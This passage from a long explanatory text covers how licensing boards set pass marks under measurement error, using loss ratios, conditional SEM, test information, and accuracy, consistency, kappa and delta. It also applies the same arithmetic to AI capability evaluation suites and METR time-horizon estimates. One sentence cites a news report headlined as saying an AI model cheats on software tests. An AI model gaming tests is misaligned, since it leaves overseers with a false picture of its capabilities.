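For a shift of one SEM, Φ(1) is 0.84 and L is 0.84/0.16, or 5.3. Among candidates who score exactly at the raised cut, 84% meet the standard and 16% don't, so raising the cut slightly further would fail 5.3 competent candidates for each one who falls short. Raising the cut by one SEM, and no more, makes sense if one false pass does as much harm as 5.3 false fails.

The formula is the minimax rule from the last section solved for L, and it leaves out what a board may know about its candidates. Taking into account the example exam's average of 70 makes the implied ratios somewhat higher. The table assumes that the panel's recommendation of 65 is the standard.

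| Move from the panel's 65 | Implied L, scores only | Implied L, example candidates | Pass rate | False passes per 1,000 | False fails per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down one SEM | 1/5.3 | 1/3.2 | 81% | 119 | 13 |
| None | 1 | 1.4 | 69% | 48 | 63 |
| Up half an SEM | 2.2 | 3.0 | 62% | 25 | 110 |
| Up one SEM | 5.3 | 6.8 | 54% | 11 | 172 |
| Up two SEMs | 43 | 49 | 39% | 1 | 316 |

If the candidates averaged 60 instead of 70, raising the cut by one SEM would imply a cost ratio of only 3.2. Fewer of those who score near the cut would be competent, so refusing them would do less harm. *Using ROC Analysis to Refine Cut Scores Following a Standard Setting Process*, a simulation study of a 40-question test, varies the cost ratio and the share of examinees in the group that the test is meant to identify, to find when a panel's cut needs refining. Always adding one SEM does not account for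 that share.

One merit of moving the cut by a set number of SEMs is that if a better test halves the SEM, the shift also halves, and the implied ratio of the harm of a false fail to that of a false pass stays the same. With a shift of a fixed number of points, the ratio changes. Public Safety Group (2015) reports that all Fisdap exams, which test trainees in emergency medical care, include a 5% allowance for measurement error so that bad luck does not fail a competent student. If a borderline student answers three questions in four correctly, 5% is about one SEM on a 75-question exam, and the allowance treats a false fail as 5.3 times as bad as a false pass. On a 200-question exam, the same 5% is 1.6 SEMs, and the ratio is more than 18.

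A modest-looking change also implies a large ratio in Witt's Disney exam, which has 40 questions. The experts' ratings average 80%, but half the candidates would fail at that cut and the theme parks would run short of staff, so the board proposes its old pass mark of 70%. If a borderline candidate has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the SEM is about 2.5 questions. The board's four-question reduction is about 1.6 SEMs, which implies that a false fail is about 17 times as bad as a false pass. Witt was willing to consider some movement because she sees more room for it in certification than in licensing, but her limit of one SEM would let the board go no lower than about 74%.

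On an AI capability test, a developer guards against missed dangers by moving the cut down. A developer who sets the trigger one SEM below the dangerous level acts as if a missed danger were 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At two SEMs below, the ratio is 43.

### Public protection and competent candidates

The argument for raising a licensing cut is that a false fail harms the candidate, while a false pass harms the public. A candidate who fails can usually study and try again, although boards that allow many attempts also pass more weak candidates. A patient has no comparable second chance and can seldom check the doctor's competence. If either candidates or patients must bear the risk of measurement error, a board can reasonably place it on the candidates, because they are the ones asking for the licence.

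Most of the argument against raising the cut is in the table. Raising it by one SEM prevents 37 false passes per 1,000 candidates but fails another 109 competent people, about three for each false pass prevented. Nearly a quarter of all competent candidates then fail, and at two SEMs 45% do. The second SEM prevents only 10 more false passes and adds 144 false fails.

A board should also ask who is recommending the higher cut. Margolis and colleagues note that experienced practitioners may want a higher pass mark because it reduces competition, while educators who use their students' results as evidence of success may want a lower one. Members who would gain from less competition can still sincerely argue that a higher cut protects the public. Margolis and colleagues regard candidates' interest in fair access to the profession as legitimate and say the final decision should reflect it.

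The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, state that a credentialing cut should depend on the knowledge the work requires, and that boards should not adjust it to control how many people pass. However, Margolis and colleagues cite Millman's 1989 finding that licensing bodies often lowered their cuts when there were too few professionals to meet demand. A board that wants more licensees can lower its cut by one SEM and describe the change as an allowance for measurement error. The written rationale matters because readers cannot tell the board's reason from the number alone.

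The rule is in tension with decision theory, which treats a shortage as a real cost of false fails and so a reason for a smaller L. The board can reconcile the two by basing the standard on what competent practice requires and letting the shortage affect only how much proof it demands that a candidate meets that standard. Margolis and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that pass rates cannot justify a cut outside the range of minimal competence.

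Wainer and Grabovsky (2017), in *The Cut-Score Operating Function*, plot the error rate against every possible cut under different assumptions about losses, so that boards can see the trade-off before they vote. The graphs show where moving the cut by a point changes the error rate a little and where it changes it a lot. On the example exam with L = 5, the total loss per 1,000 candidates is 303 at a cut of 65, 227 at 68.9 (one SEM higher) and 220 at the best cut, 68.2. A board that accepts a ratio of about 5 can therefore add one SEM as a rule of thumb and come close to the minimum loss. With L = 1, the same move raises the total loss from 111 to 183.

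### Does the shift count the risk twice?

Critics of a raised cut can object that the panel has already allowed for danger. The training that panels receive offers some evidence for this. Fabrey and colleagues say that judges rating a question should consider, among other things, the risk of a practitioner lacking the knowledge it tests. If judges raise their ratings on safety questions for that reason, their recommendation already contains a margin, and the board's SEM adjustment adds a second.

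Whether this is double counting depends on whether the judges already allowed for lucky scores when they set the standard. They may have considered the danger of bad practice only to decide how much a safe practitioner must know, which is the proper basis for a standard. The board can then legitimately consider that danger again when it asks for strong evidence that a candidate meets the standard. An Angoff judge who follows the instructions makes no allowance for a false pass.

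But judges may already have added a safety margin. Suppose they thought a true score of 63 was enough but recommended 65 to be safe. If the board then adds one SEM, the cut is 5.9 points, or 1.5 SEMs, above the level the judges thought was enough. The implied loss ratio is about 14, although the board thinks it has chosen 5.3, so the objection is correct in this case.

The recommended number is the same in both cases, so the board has to find out what the panel did. Margolis and colleagues say that before a board changes a cut to allow for resits, it should check whether the panel was told to consider them. If it was, they say, a further change may be inappropriate. A board can make the same check for risk. It can also compare the judges' estimates with the answers of candidates who scored close to the recommended cut. If the judges overestimated those candidates only on safety questions,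 they probably built in a margin.

Pass rates can influence the cut twice in the same way. In Witt's account, the judges predict the pass rate and may object if it looks unreasonable, and the board then reviews the projected pass rate. The cleanest arrangement is for the panel to estimate only what a barely competent candidate would score, and for the board to state its loss ratio separately. James and Stone support giving the board that job in *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, a published question and answer. Stone says that measurement can help set a standard, but that the decision is ultimately one of evaluation.

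### Why outcomes do not settle the question

A board could better judge how far to move a cut if it knew how much more harm people who scored just below it would do in practice than people who scored just above. Margolis and colleagues call this kind of evidence the gold standard, but say that licensing bodies cannot obtain it because people who fail never receive a licence. Fabrey and colleagues similarly say that boards typically have no external criterion to show that one cut is more correct than another.

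Certification comes closer, because a doctor without a specialty certificate can often still practise. In internal medicine, according to studies that Margolis and colleagues review, certified doctors are five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action. The evidence from licensing covers only people who passed. In Quebec, doctors' scores on licensing and certification exams were related to the quality of their preventive care and disease management four to seven years later. These findings support the claim that the exams measure something that matters to patients, but a board can't learn from them how dangerous the candidates it refused would have been. The findings would also look much the same if the cut were a few points higher or lower.

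A board could learn more by lowering its cut and following the people it newly admitted. Of every 1,000 candidates on the example exam, 147 score between 65 and 68.9, and 37 of those fall short of the standard. The board would have to license all 147 to observe the 37, and it still wouldn't know which ones they were. Tracking candidates who fail and pass later is a poor substitute, because they have usually studied in between.

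The harm from false fails is even harder to observe. An incompetent practitioner who harms somebody may face a complaint, a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing, but no patient knows to complain when a board refuses a person who would have been a good nurse. Fabrey and colleagues suggest that licensing programmes consider disciplinary records when they judge whether a cut protects the public. A high rate of disciplinary action may be a reason to raise the cut, but a low rate is consistent with both a well-placed cut and one that is much too high.

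## How precise must a test be near its cut?

A board that moves its cut by one SEM needs an SEM that is accurate at the cut, but the example exam's 3.9 points is only an average. Luck rarely changes the result of a candidate far from the cut, so an exam that measures well around 65 can measure strong candidates badly and still decide almost every case correctly.

### The error at one score

The simplest estimate of the conditional SEM borrows the coin-toss model of short tests, in which the questions are a random draw from a large pool. For a candidate who gets x questions right out of n,

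conditional SEM = √(x(n − x)/(n − 1))

On a 100-question exam, this gives an error of 4.8 points at a score of 65 and 2.2 points at 95. The error is largest in the middle of the scale, where each answer could easily be right or wrong, and shrinks towards the ends.

Nelson (2007), in *Some Issues Related to the Use of Cut Scores*, applied the formula to a 70-question test that 609 people had taken. The overall SEM was 3.32 questions. At a cut of 49, or 70% of the questions, the formula gave 3.86, and at a cut of 35 it gave 4.21.

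These figures are somewhat too high for most exams, because test makers don't draw questions at random. They give every edition a similar mix of topics and difficulty, so a candidate's score varies less between editions than the coin model implies. In 1984 Frederic Lord proposed multiplying every binomial figure by a constant that makes the errors consistent with the exam's estimated reliability. For Nelson's test this lowered the error at a score of 49 from 3.86 to 3.47, which is still above the overall SEM.

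If the example exam has 100 questions, Lord's correction multiplies the binomial figures by about 0.86, and the conditional SEM at 65 is 4.1 points. With a loss ratio of 5, using this figure instead of the average SEM of 3.9 raises the minimax cut from 68.7 to 69.0. The change is small because most candidates score fairly close to 65, so the average error is similar to the error there. The difference would matter more for an honours mark at 90, where the conditional SEM is about 2.6 and a board that used 3.9 would overstate the error by half.

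The National Board for Respiratory Care (NBRC), which examines respiratory therapists in the United States, uses a single SEM in its advice to candidates who fail. For the adult critical care exam, NBRC's *Accuracy of a Testing Result* multiplies an SEM of 5.01 by 2.58 to get a 99% range that extends 13 points either side of the cut of 102. It tells candidates who score below 89 that they certainly lack the ability to pass. If the error at the cut exceeded the overall SEM by 16%, as the uncorrected formula implied for Nelson's test, the range would extend 15 points either side and the limit would be 87. That two-point difference is tolerable in advice about when to resit. The same document describes the influence of error on scores as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a range 26 points wide.

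### Test information

Item response theory, which Rudner considered laborious for yes-or-no decisions, is useful for designing the exams that feed them. Because it puts questions on the same scale as candidates, a test maker can work out how precise an exam will be at any level of ability before anybody sits it. In the Rasch model, the simplest case, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

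P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the candidate's ability is one logit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two logits above.

Information measures how sharply the answers pin down a candidate's ability at a given level. A question that nearly everybody at that level gets right reveals almost nothing, and neither does one that nearly everybody gets wrong. In the Rasch model, a question's information is P × (1 − P), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the candidate has an even chance. The information from separate questions adds up, and

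standard error of the ability estimate = 1/√(total information)

If all 100 questions on an exam match the ability of a candidate at the cut, the information there is 25 and the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.20 logits. If the questions are all two logits too easy, that candidate gets 88% of them right, each question contributes 0.105 to the information, and the standard error is 0.31. The easy exam would need about 238 questions to be as precise as the first. Questions two logits too hard reduce precision by the same amount.

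The easy exam leads to more wrong decisions than the matched one. A candidate 0.4 logits below the standard would get about 40% of the matched questions right, compared with 50% for a borderline candidate. With the cut at the standard, this candidate would pass about 2% of the time on the matched exam and about 10% of the time on the easy one.

This is consistent with the binomial formula, in which the error in points is smallest near the top of the scale, because large differences in ability there produce only small differences in score. Suppose that all 100 questions are equally difficult. A candidate with a true score of 95 has an error of only 2.2 points, but this equals 0.46 logits of ability. At a true score of 65, the error is 4.8 points but only 0.21 logits. A board that chose an easy exam for its small SEM in points would therefore choose one that is worse at telling candidates apart.

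### Building an exam around the cut

A test maker with a bank of questions of known difficulty can concentrate the information at the cut by choosing questions that borderline candidates have about an even chance of answering correctly. The table compares this design with an exam whose questions range evenly from three logits below the cut to three logits above it. Both exams have 100 questions that fit the Rasch model.

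| Candidate's distance from the cut (logits) | Standard error, all questions at the cut | Standard error, questions spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The spread-out exam would need about 166 questions to be as precise at the cut as the targeted one, but it measures very strong and very weak candidates better. A licensing board loses little by targeting, since a candidate three logits above the cut will pass either way. But a university awarding scholarships based on the targeted exam's scores would get a poor ranking of the best candidates, and the weakest candidates would learn little about how much they need to improve.

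Questions don't have to match the pass mark exactly in difficulty. Those one logit off lose about a fifth of their information, so 127 of them give the same precision as 100 on target. Guessing reduces information more. If candidates who don't know an answer guess right one time in four, the most informative questions are about 0.3 logits easier than the borderline candidate's level, and each carries about 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25. The board then needs about 160 of them to reach a standard error of 0.20.

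### How small the error has to be

The acceptable SEM varies from exam to exam. Margolis and colleagues draw on Michael Kane's 1996 idea of error tolerance, which is how much error is acceptable in a decision, given the harm that each kind of mistake does. A larger conditional SEM at the cut makes decisions less certain, but an error of four points affects few of them if hardly anybody scores near the cut.

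A board can turn its tolerance into a required SEM by naming two true scores and the risk it accepts at each. Suppose that it accepts a 5% chance of licensing a candidate at 60 and a 10% chance of refusing one at 70. On a bell curve, the cut then has to lie at least 1.64 SEMs above 60 and at least 1.28 SEMs below 70, so

largest acceptable SEM = (70 − 60)/(1.64 + 1.28) = 3.4

The example exam's conditional SEM of 4.1 is too large. As a percentage of the questions, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so the board needs about 146 questions of the same kind instead of 100, with the cut at 65.6% correct.

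An AI developer with the same tolerance would accept a 5% chance of missing a model whose true score is 70% and a 10% chance of a false alarm for a model whose true score is 60%. It would need the same number of tasks and would set the trigger at 64.4%.

People outside the testing programme cannot check a calculation like this from the overall SEM alone. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Nelson quotes, therefore asked test makers to report the SEM near each cut and to justify any assumption that the error is the same across the scale. According to its commentary, this is usually feasible with ordinary sample sizes, though that depends on the method. One older approach compares each candidate's results on two halves of the test and averages the differences at each score. Nelson shows that it produced a jagged, unreliable curve with 359 test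 takers and a fairly smooth one with more than 15,000. Methods that adjust the binomial formula need far less data. Margolis and colleagues report that, for licensing and certification, the 2014 edition puts the consistency of pass-fail decisions first.

### AI test suites

The same arithmetic applies to a suite of tasks for an AI model. The most useful tasks are those a model right at the dangerous level would complete about half the time. Tasks that are far too hard can make a dangerous model look safe. On a suite of 20 tasks, each four logits above the dangerous level, a model at that level has about a 2% chance on each task and scores zero on 70% of runs. A harmless model also scores zero, so the result can't distinguish them. If the tasks are far too easy, models well short of the dangerous level also get nearly full marks, and the developer has little basis for choosing a trigger.

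METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reached the limits of its own task suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, which expresses ability as a length of time. METR assigns each task the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The logarithm of task length takes the place of difficulty in the Rasch model.

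A suite with many tasks can still contain few informative ones. If a tenfold increase in length makes a task two logits harder, a one-minute task gives about a hundredth as much information as a 16-hour task for a model with a 16-hour time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, and METR considers measurements in this range unstable. The interval extends less than one doubling below 16 hours but nearly two above, because the suite has too few long tasks to limit the estimate from above as tightly as the many shorter tasks limit it from below.

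The wide upper side of that interval is the dangerous one. If a developer decided that a time horizon of 40 hours called for stronger safeguards, this result could not rule out that the model needs them, since 40 hours is well inside the interval. METR's estimate for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to put an upper bound on its ability. It quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

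Adding tasks of the right difficulty helps a great deal. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the estimate to the bound shrank by about 44%. Adding a third more tasks in the old mix would have cut it by only about 14%, so most of the gain probably came from the new long tasks, though luck in the individual runs may account for some of it.

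The gain didn't last, because the models improved. METR's (2026) progress report for February describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated. When METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular AI research competition. Five pass-or-fail tasks, even perfectly matched to the model, would leave a standard error of 0.9 logits. A competition result gives more information than a pass or a fail, but a suite of five tasks still needs support from other evidence. METR did not intend its work to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

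METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. A task that every model fails gives little information about the differences between them, but it leaves room on the scale to measure later models.

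### Knowing how hard the tasks are

Targeting works only if the testers know how difficult each task is. An exam board learns this from the answers of earlier candidates, many of them near the cut. An AI developer testing for an ability that no model has yet reached has no such candidates. As a substitute, METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans to complete.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect substitute for its difficulty to AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to re-estimate the time horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, and related difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes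 to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Very easy tasks can even distort the result, because METR's fitted curve is very sensitive to how models do on them (METR, 2026). If a model fails a few tasks that should be trivial for it, the curve becomes shallower, which tends to raise the 50% time horizon and lower the 80% one. Reasonable alternative curves reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

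Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite had measured human times; the rest were estimated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the intervals for individual models widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that shifts all models by the same factor does not change the trend. But a trigger is a fixed point on the scale, so the same error could put a model on the wrong side of it, however many tasks the suite contained.

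## How often are pass/fail decisions wrong or inconsistent?

A testing programme that knows how precise its scores are can estimate how many of its decisions are wrong. Classification accuracy is the share of decisions that match the candidates' true categories. Classification consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same decision on two equivalent tests. The public cares most about accuracy, but nobody can observe it because the true scores are unknown. Boards could observe consistency by testing everybody twice, but they hardly ever do. Programmes therefore use a statistical model of score errors to estimate both figures from a single sitting.

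### Counting the wrong decisions

Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, estimates the share of candidates a test misclassifies. For each true score, he calculates the chance that a candidate lands on the wrong side of the cut. If errors follow a normal distribution, this chance is the area beyond the cut under a normal curve centred on the true score, with the SEM as its standard deviation. He then multiplies each chance by the share of candidates with that true score and adds up the results.

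When the standard and the cut are both 65 in the example exam, a candidate with a true score of 61 has a 15% chance of passing. About 2.7% of candidates have a true score within half a point of 61, so this group adds 0.15 × 2.7%, or 0.4% of all candidates, to the false passes. Repeating this calculation for every true score and adding the results gives the following totals.

| True score | Share of candidates | Chance of a wrong decision | Wrong decisions, share of all candidates |
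|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57 | 7.9% | under 1% | under 0.1% (false passes) |
| 57 to 61 | 8.5% | 7% | 0.6% (false passes) |
| 61 to 65 | 12.9% | 32% | 4.1% (false passes) |
| 65 to 69 | 16.3% | 31% | 5.0% (false fails) |
| 69 to 73 | 17.1% | 7% | 1.2% (false fails) |
| Above 73 | 37.2% | under 1% | 0.1% (false fails) |

About 4.8% of all candidates are false passes and 6.3% are false fails, so the exam's accuracy is 88.9%. Candidates within four points of the pass mark make up 29% of the group and account for more than four-fifths of the errors. The second column uses the standard deviation of true scores, 9.2, instead of that of observed scores, 10.

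Rudner simulates a 50-question test with the cut at about the 40th percentile. He expects 5.0% false fails and 6.5% false passes, an accuracy of 88.5%. The test is less reliable than the 0.92 he reports. His average standard error, 0.393 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, implies a reliability of about 0.85, the same as the example exam's, and 0.92 appears to be the square root of that figure. When he adds ten questions that are most informative at the cut, making the test a fifth longer, false fails drop to 3.6% and false passes to 4.8%, a reduction of over a quarter in total errors.

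### What one accuracy figure hides

If the board in the example raises its cut to 68.2, the best cut when a false pass is five times as bad as a false fail, false passes fall from 4.8% to 1.5% of all candidates and false fails rise from 6.3% to 14.9%. With this loss ratio of 5, the total loss falls by about a quarter, even though accuracy drops from 88.9% to 83.6%. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it is the right summary only for a board whose loss ratio is 1.

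Rudner instead lowers the cut on his simulated test, which reduces false fails from 5.0% to 2.7% and raises false passes from 6.5% to 9.8%. Accuracy hardly changes, at 87.5%, but the chance that an unqualified candidate passes rises from about 16% to 24%. He calls lowering the cut to allow for measurement error misguided. A board could still have another reason to do it. The lower cut prevents 2.3 false fails for every 3.3 false passes it adds, so it reduces total harm if a false fail is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false pass.

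Accuracy can also be measured against the wrong benchmark. Programmes often treat the cut as the standard and count a decision as correct if the candidate's true score would have led to the same decision at that cut. For a board that has moved its cut to 68.2 as a safeguard, this gives 87.6% accuracy and 5.9% false passes. But most of the candidates counted as false passes have true scores between 65 and 68.2, so the board considers them competent. Measured against the standard of 65, false passes are only 1.5%. A board that has moved its cut should enter the standard and the cut separately, as Rudner does.

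### Estimating consistency from one sitting

Suppose that a candidate has a probability p of passing. The chance of the same result on two equivalent tests is the chance of passing both plus the chance of failing both:

p² + (1 − p)²

A candidate whose true score is at the cut has an even chance of passing and would get the same result on two tests only half the time. A candidate with a true score of 61, where p is 15%, would get the same result 74% of the time. A programme's consistency is the average of these percentages over its candidates, and the main methods differ in how they estimate p and how they average.

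Subkoviak's 1976 method estimates each candidate's p separately, using the coin-toss model for the errors, and averages over the candidates who sat the test. It assumes no shape for the distribution of true scores. Huynh's method, from the same year, assumes a beta distribution and derives the results of two tests from it directly. Mellenbergh and van der Linden point out in *The Internal and External Optimality of Decisions Based on Tests* that the methods differ less than they seem to. When scores have a single peak, Subkoviak recommends correcting each candidate's score towards the group average, and this correction amounts to Huynh's model. They prefer Huynh's version because it weights by true scores, while Subkoviak's weights by observed scores, which contain error.

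Both methods were designed for questions marked right or wrong. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, extended the approach to scores of any kind, including weighted mixtures of essays and multiple-choice questions. They calculate an effective test length, the number of right-or-wrong questions that would give the same precision as the actual scores:

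effective length = [(average − minimum) × (maximum − average) − r × SD²] / [SD² × (1 − r)]

where r is the reliability. For the example exam, scored from 0 to 100, this is (70 × 30 − 85)/15, or about 134 questions. If the exam has 100 questions, the extra 34 come from the control over topics and difficulty that Lord's correction also allows for. Livingston and Lewis then fit a beta distribution with adjustable end points to the true scores, use the binomial model for the errors, and adjust the result to match the actual pass rate. The method relies on the reliability estimate, and an error there carries through to everything else.

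Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, calculates the chance of each possible score at each level of ability from the characteristics of the questions. His method assumes that a single ability drives the answers, that the answers are independent once ability is known, and that the chosen model fits. On a mathematics test taken by 500 seventh-graders, it gave a consistency (the share of pupils who would get the same result on two tests) of about 88%, while Livingston and Lewis's method gave 85.5% for the same scores.

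The gap comes mostly from different definitions of an equivalent test. Lee's method assumes a second test whose questions match the first test's exactly in difficulty and other characteristics. Livingston and Lewis's binomial model assumes a new random draw of questions, which may be harder or easier. Most licensing exams fall between the two, since test makers match their editions carefully but not question by question. Like other estimates from a single sitting, both leave out day-to-day variation and so probably overstate consistency.

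A simpler method assumes that scores on two equivalent tests follow bell curves and that the correlation between them equals the test's reliability. For the example exam with the cut at 65, it gives a consistency of 84.5%. This is lower than the accuracy of 88.9% because consistency compares two tests that both contain error, while accuracy compares one test with an error-free category. *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) compared five methods on simulated exams with different lengths and cuts. The bell-curve method and Livingston and Lewis's method were relatively accurate. Two others, one of which builds new tests by resampling each candidate's own answers, did worse until Wan and colleagues corrected them for bias.

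### Kappa and the position of the cut

Two tests can agree often simply because nearly everybody passes. In 1974 Swaminathan, Hambleton and Algina proposed coefficient kappa to allow for this. The agreement to be expected by chance is the agreement between two unrelated tests that had the same pass rate, and kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the exam achieves:

kappa = (consistency − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

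With the cut at 65, 69% of the example candidates pass. Two unrelated tests with that pass rate would agree on 0.69² + 0.31², or 57%, of candidates. The example test's consistency is 84.5%, so kappa is (0.845 − 0.573)/(1 − 0.573), or 0.64. For Lee's mathematics test, chance agreement is 54% and consistency is 88%, so kappa is 0.74.

The effect is far stronger when an exam is easy to pass. Suppose the same candidates sit the same exam for an occupation whose standard and cut are both 50. Consistency rises to 97.7%, but chance agreement is 95.6%, so kappa falls to 0.49. Accuracy is 98.5%. Passing everybody would be just as accurate, because 98.5% of the candidates meet the standard. About a quarter of the unqualified candidates pass, compared with 16% when the standard and the cut are 65.

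The same influence appears in real exam results. The Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2024* covers three sessions of an exam that medical graduates take on the way to a licence. In every session, the pass score was 226 and the reliability was 0.93. The Council used Livingston and Lewis's method.

| Session | Candidates | Average score | Pass rate | Consistency | Accuracy | False passes | False fails |
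|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4,040 | 243 | 76% | 92% | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| August | 1,621 | 231 | 60% | 89% | 93% | 4% | 4% |
| October | 2,027 | 221 | 48% | 89% | 92% | 4% | 4% |

The exam was equally reliable each time, but in April most candidates were Canadian graduates on their first attempt, whose average was well above the pass score. In October the average was close to the pass score, so more results depended on luck. Kappa, calculated from the published consistency and pass rates, is about 0.78 in April, 0.77 in August and 0.78 in October, so almost all the difference in consistency comes from where candidates scored relative to the pass score.

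The split between false passes and false fails also matters to hospitals. False passes were 2% of all candidates in April and 4% in October. Fewer people passed in October, so the difference was larger among those who passed. Roughly 8% of October's passes went to people whose true score was below 226, compared with under 3% of April's. These percentages are approximate because the Council rounds its error rates, and they describe a single sitting, before any retakes.

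Margolis and colleagues advise programmes to consider these effects when choosing an index, since the position of the pass mark can inflate or depress some indices. They also note that lay people understand "90% or 95% confidence" in the accuracy of pass/fail decisions more easily than a conditional SEM. But lay readers can't tell from that figure alone whether it is due to the exam or to the pass rate, or how the remaining 5% or 10% divides between passing incompetent candidates and failing competent ones.

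### Coefficient delta

Mellenbergh and van der Linden object to consistency as a measure of quality because it depends on the cut but not on the standard. Suppose that half the candidates meet the standard and the cut is the lowest possible score. Everybody passes on both tests, so the decisions are perfectly consistent, but half of them are wrong.

They also argue that kappa does not suit this purpose. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure how well clinicians agree when they sort patients into unordered categories, such as diagnoses. Passing and failing are ordered, and one kind of disagreement may matter more than another. A weighted version of kappa exists, but Mellenbergh and van der Linden see no rational way to choose the weights, because the harm from a decision depends on the candidate's true standing, which a second test does not reveal.

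Their alternative, coefficient delta, which they had proposed in 1978, starts from the expected loss:

delta = (Rn − R)/(Rn − Rc)

R is the expected loss from the actual decisions. Rn is the expected loss if scores contained no information about true scores, and Rc is the expected loss if they contained complete information, with the cut and the distribution of scores unchanged. Delta is 1 if the exam does as well as a perfect one with the same cut, and 0 if it does no better than chance. For the example exam with a cut of 65 and L = 5, the losses per 1,000 candidates are 303 for R, 1,234 for Rn and 15 for Rc, so delta is (1,234 − 303)/(1,234 − 15), or 0.76.

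With L = 1, delta is also 0.76. The pass rate and the share of competent candidates are fixed in all three situations, so every extra false pass comes with one extra false fail. Each difference in the formula is therefore (1 + L) times a difference in false passes, and 1 + L cancels. Delta was meant to take the losses into account, but for a pass/fail decision with threshold loss it does not depend on them. Mellenbergh and van der Linden show that with linear loss and the usual formula for estimating true scores, delta equals the ordinary reliability, which is 0.85 for the example exam wherever the board puts the cut.

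| Example exam, standard at 65 | Cut at 65 | Cut at 68.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| Consistency | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delta (threshold loss) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Total loss per 1,000, L = 1 | 111 | 164 |
| Total loss per 1,000, L = 5 | 303 | about 220 |

Raising the cut improves delta from 0.76 to 0.91 even for a board with L = 1, whose total loss rises by almost half, while kappa barely changes. Mellenbergh and van der Linden are right that the quality of a decision depends on true categories and losses, but a board comparing cuts should use the expected loss itself, which needs no standardising. Delta is better for comparing how informative two tests are once the cut is settled. On six tests from a statistics course, Mellenbergh and van der Linden found that delta was always higher than kappa, so it made the same decisions look better.

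### Small programmes and AI models

All these indices are averages over a population, and some professions have too few candidates to estimate them precisely. Suppose that 30 people sit two editions of the example exam and their scores have a correlation of 0.85. The 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.71 to 0.93. Under the bell-curve method, the share of candidates with inconsistent results could then be anywhere from 11% to 22%. That range assumes the board knows the pass rate exactly, which it doesn't with only 30 candidates.

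Margolis and colleagues conclude that neither the older nor the newer methods solve this problem satisfactorily. Resampling may help, but they want more research on its use in licensing exams. In the meantime, they suggest asking what a teacher would ask of a classroom test, which is whether it has enough questions on each important topic to support a judgment. An accreditation standard for certification programmes similarly allows programmes with too few candidates to describe the procedures that make their decisions reasonable and fair. Both approaches can show that a board took care, but they don't provide an error rate.

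Rudner's method is even harder for AI developers to apply. Its second step needs the share of models at each level of true capability, but a company releases only a few leading models a year. These are not a random sample, because each is usually more capable than the last, so last year's models are a poor guide to next year's.

A test can look very accurate because of which models were tested. Suppose a developer sets its trigger at 61.3 for a dangerous level of 65, with an SEM of 3.9, and tests ten models whose true scores are all about 45. Virtually every decision would be correct, so the developer could report 100% accuracy. A new model exactly at the dangerous level would still score below the trigger about one time in six. The developer could also raise its reported accuracy by adding more old, weak models to the calculation, just as an easy licensing exam looks accurate because almost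 every candidate is competent.

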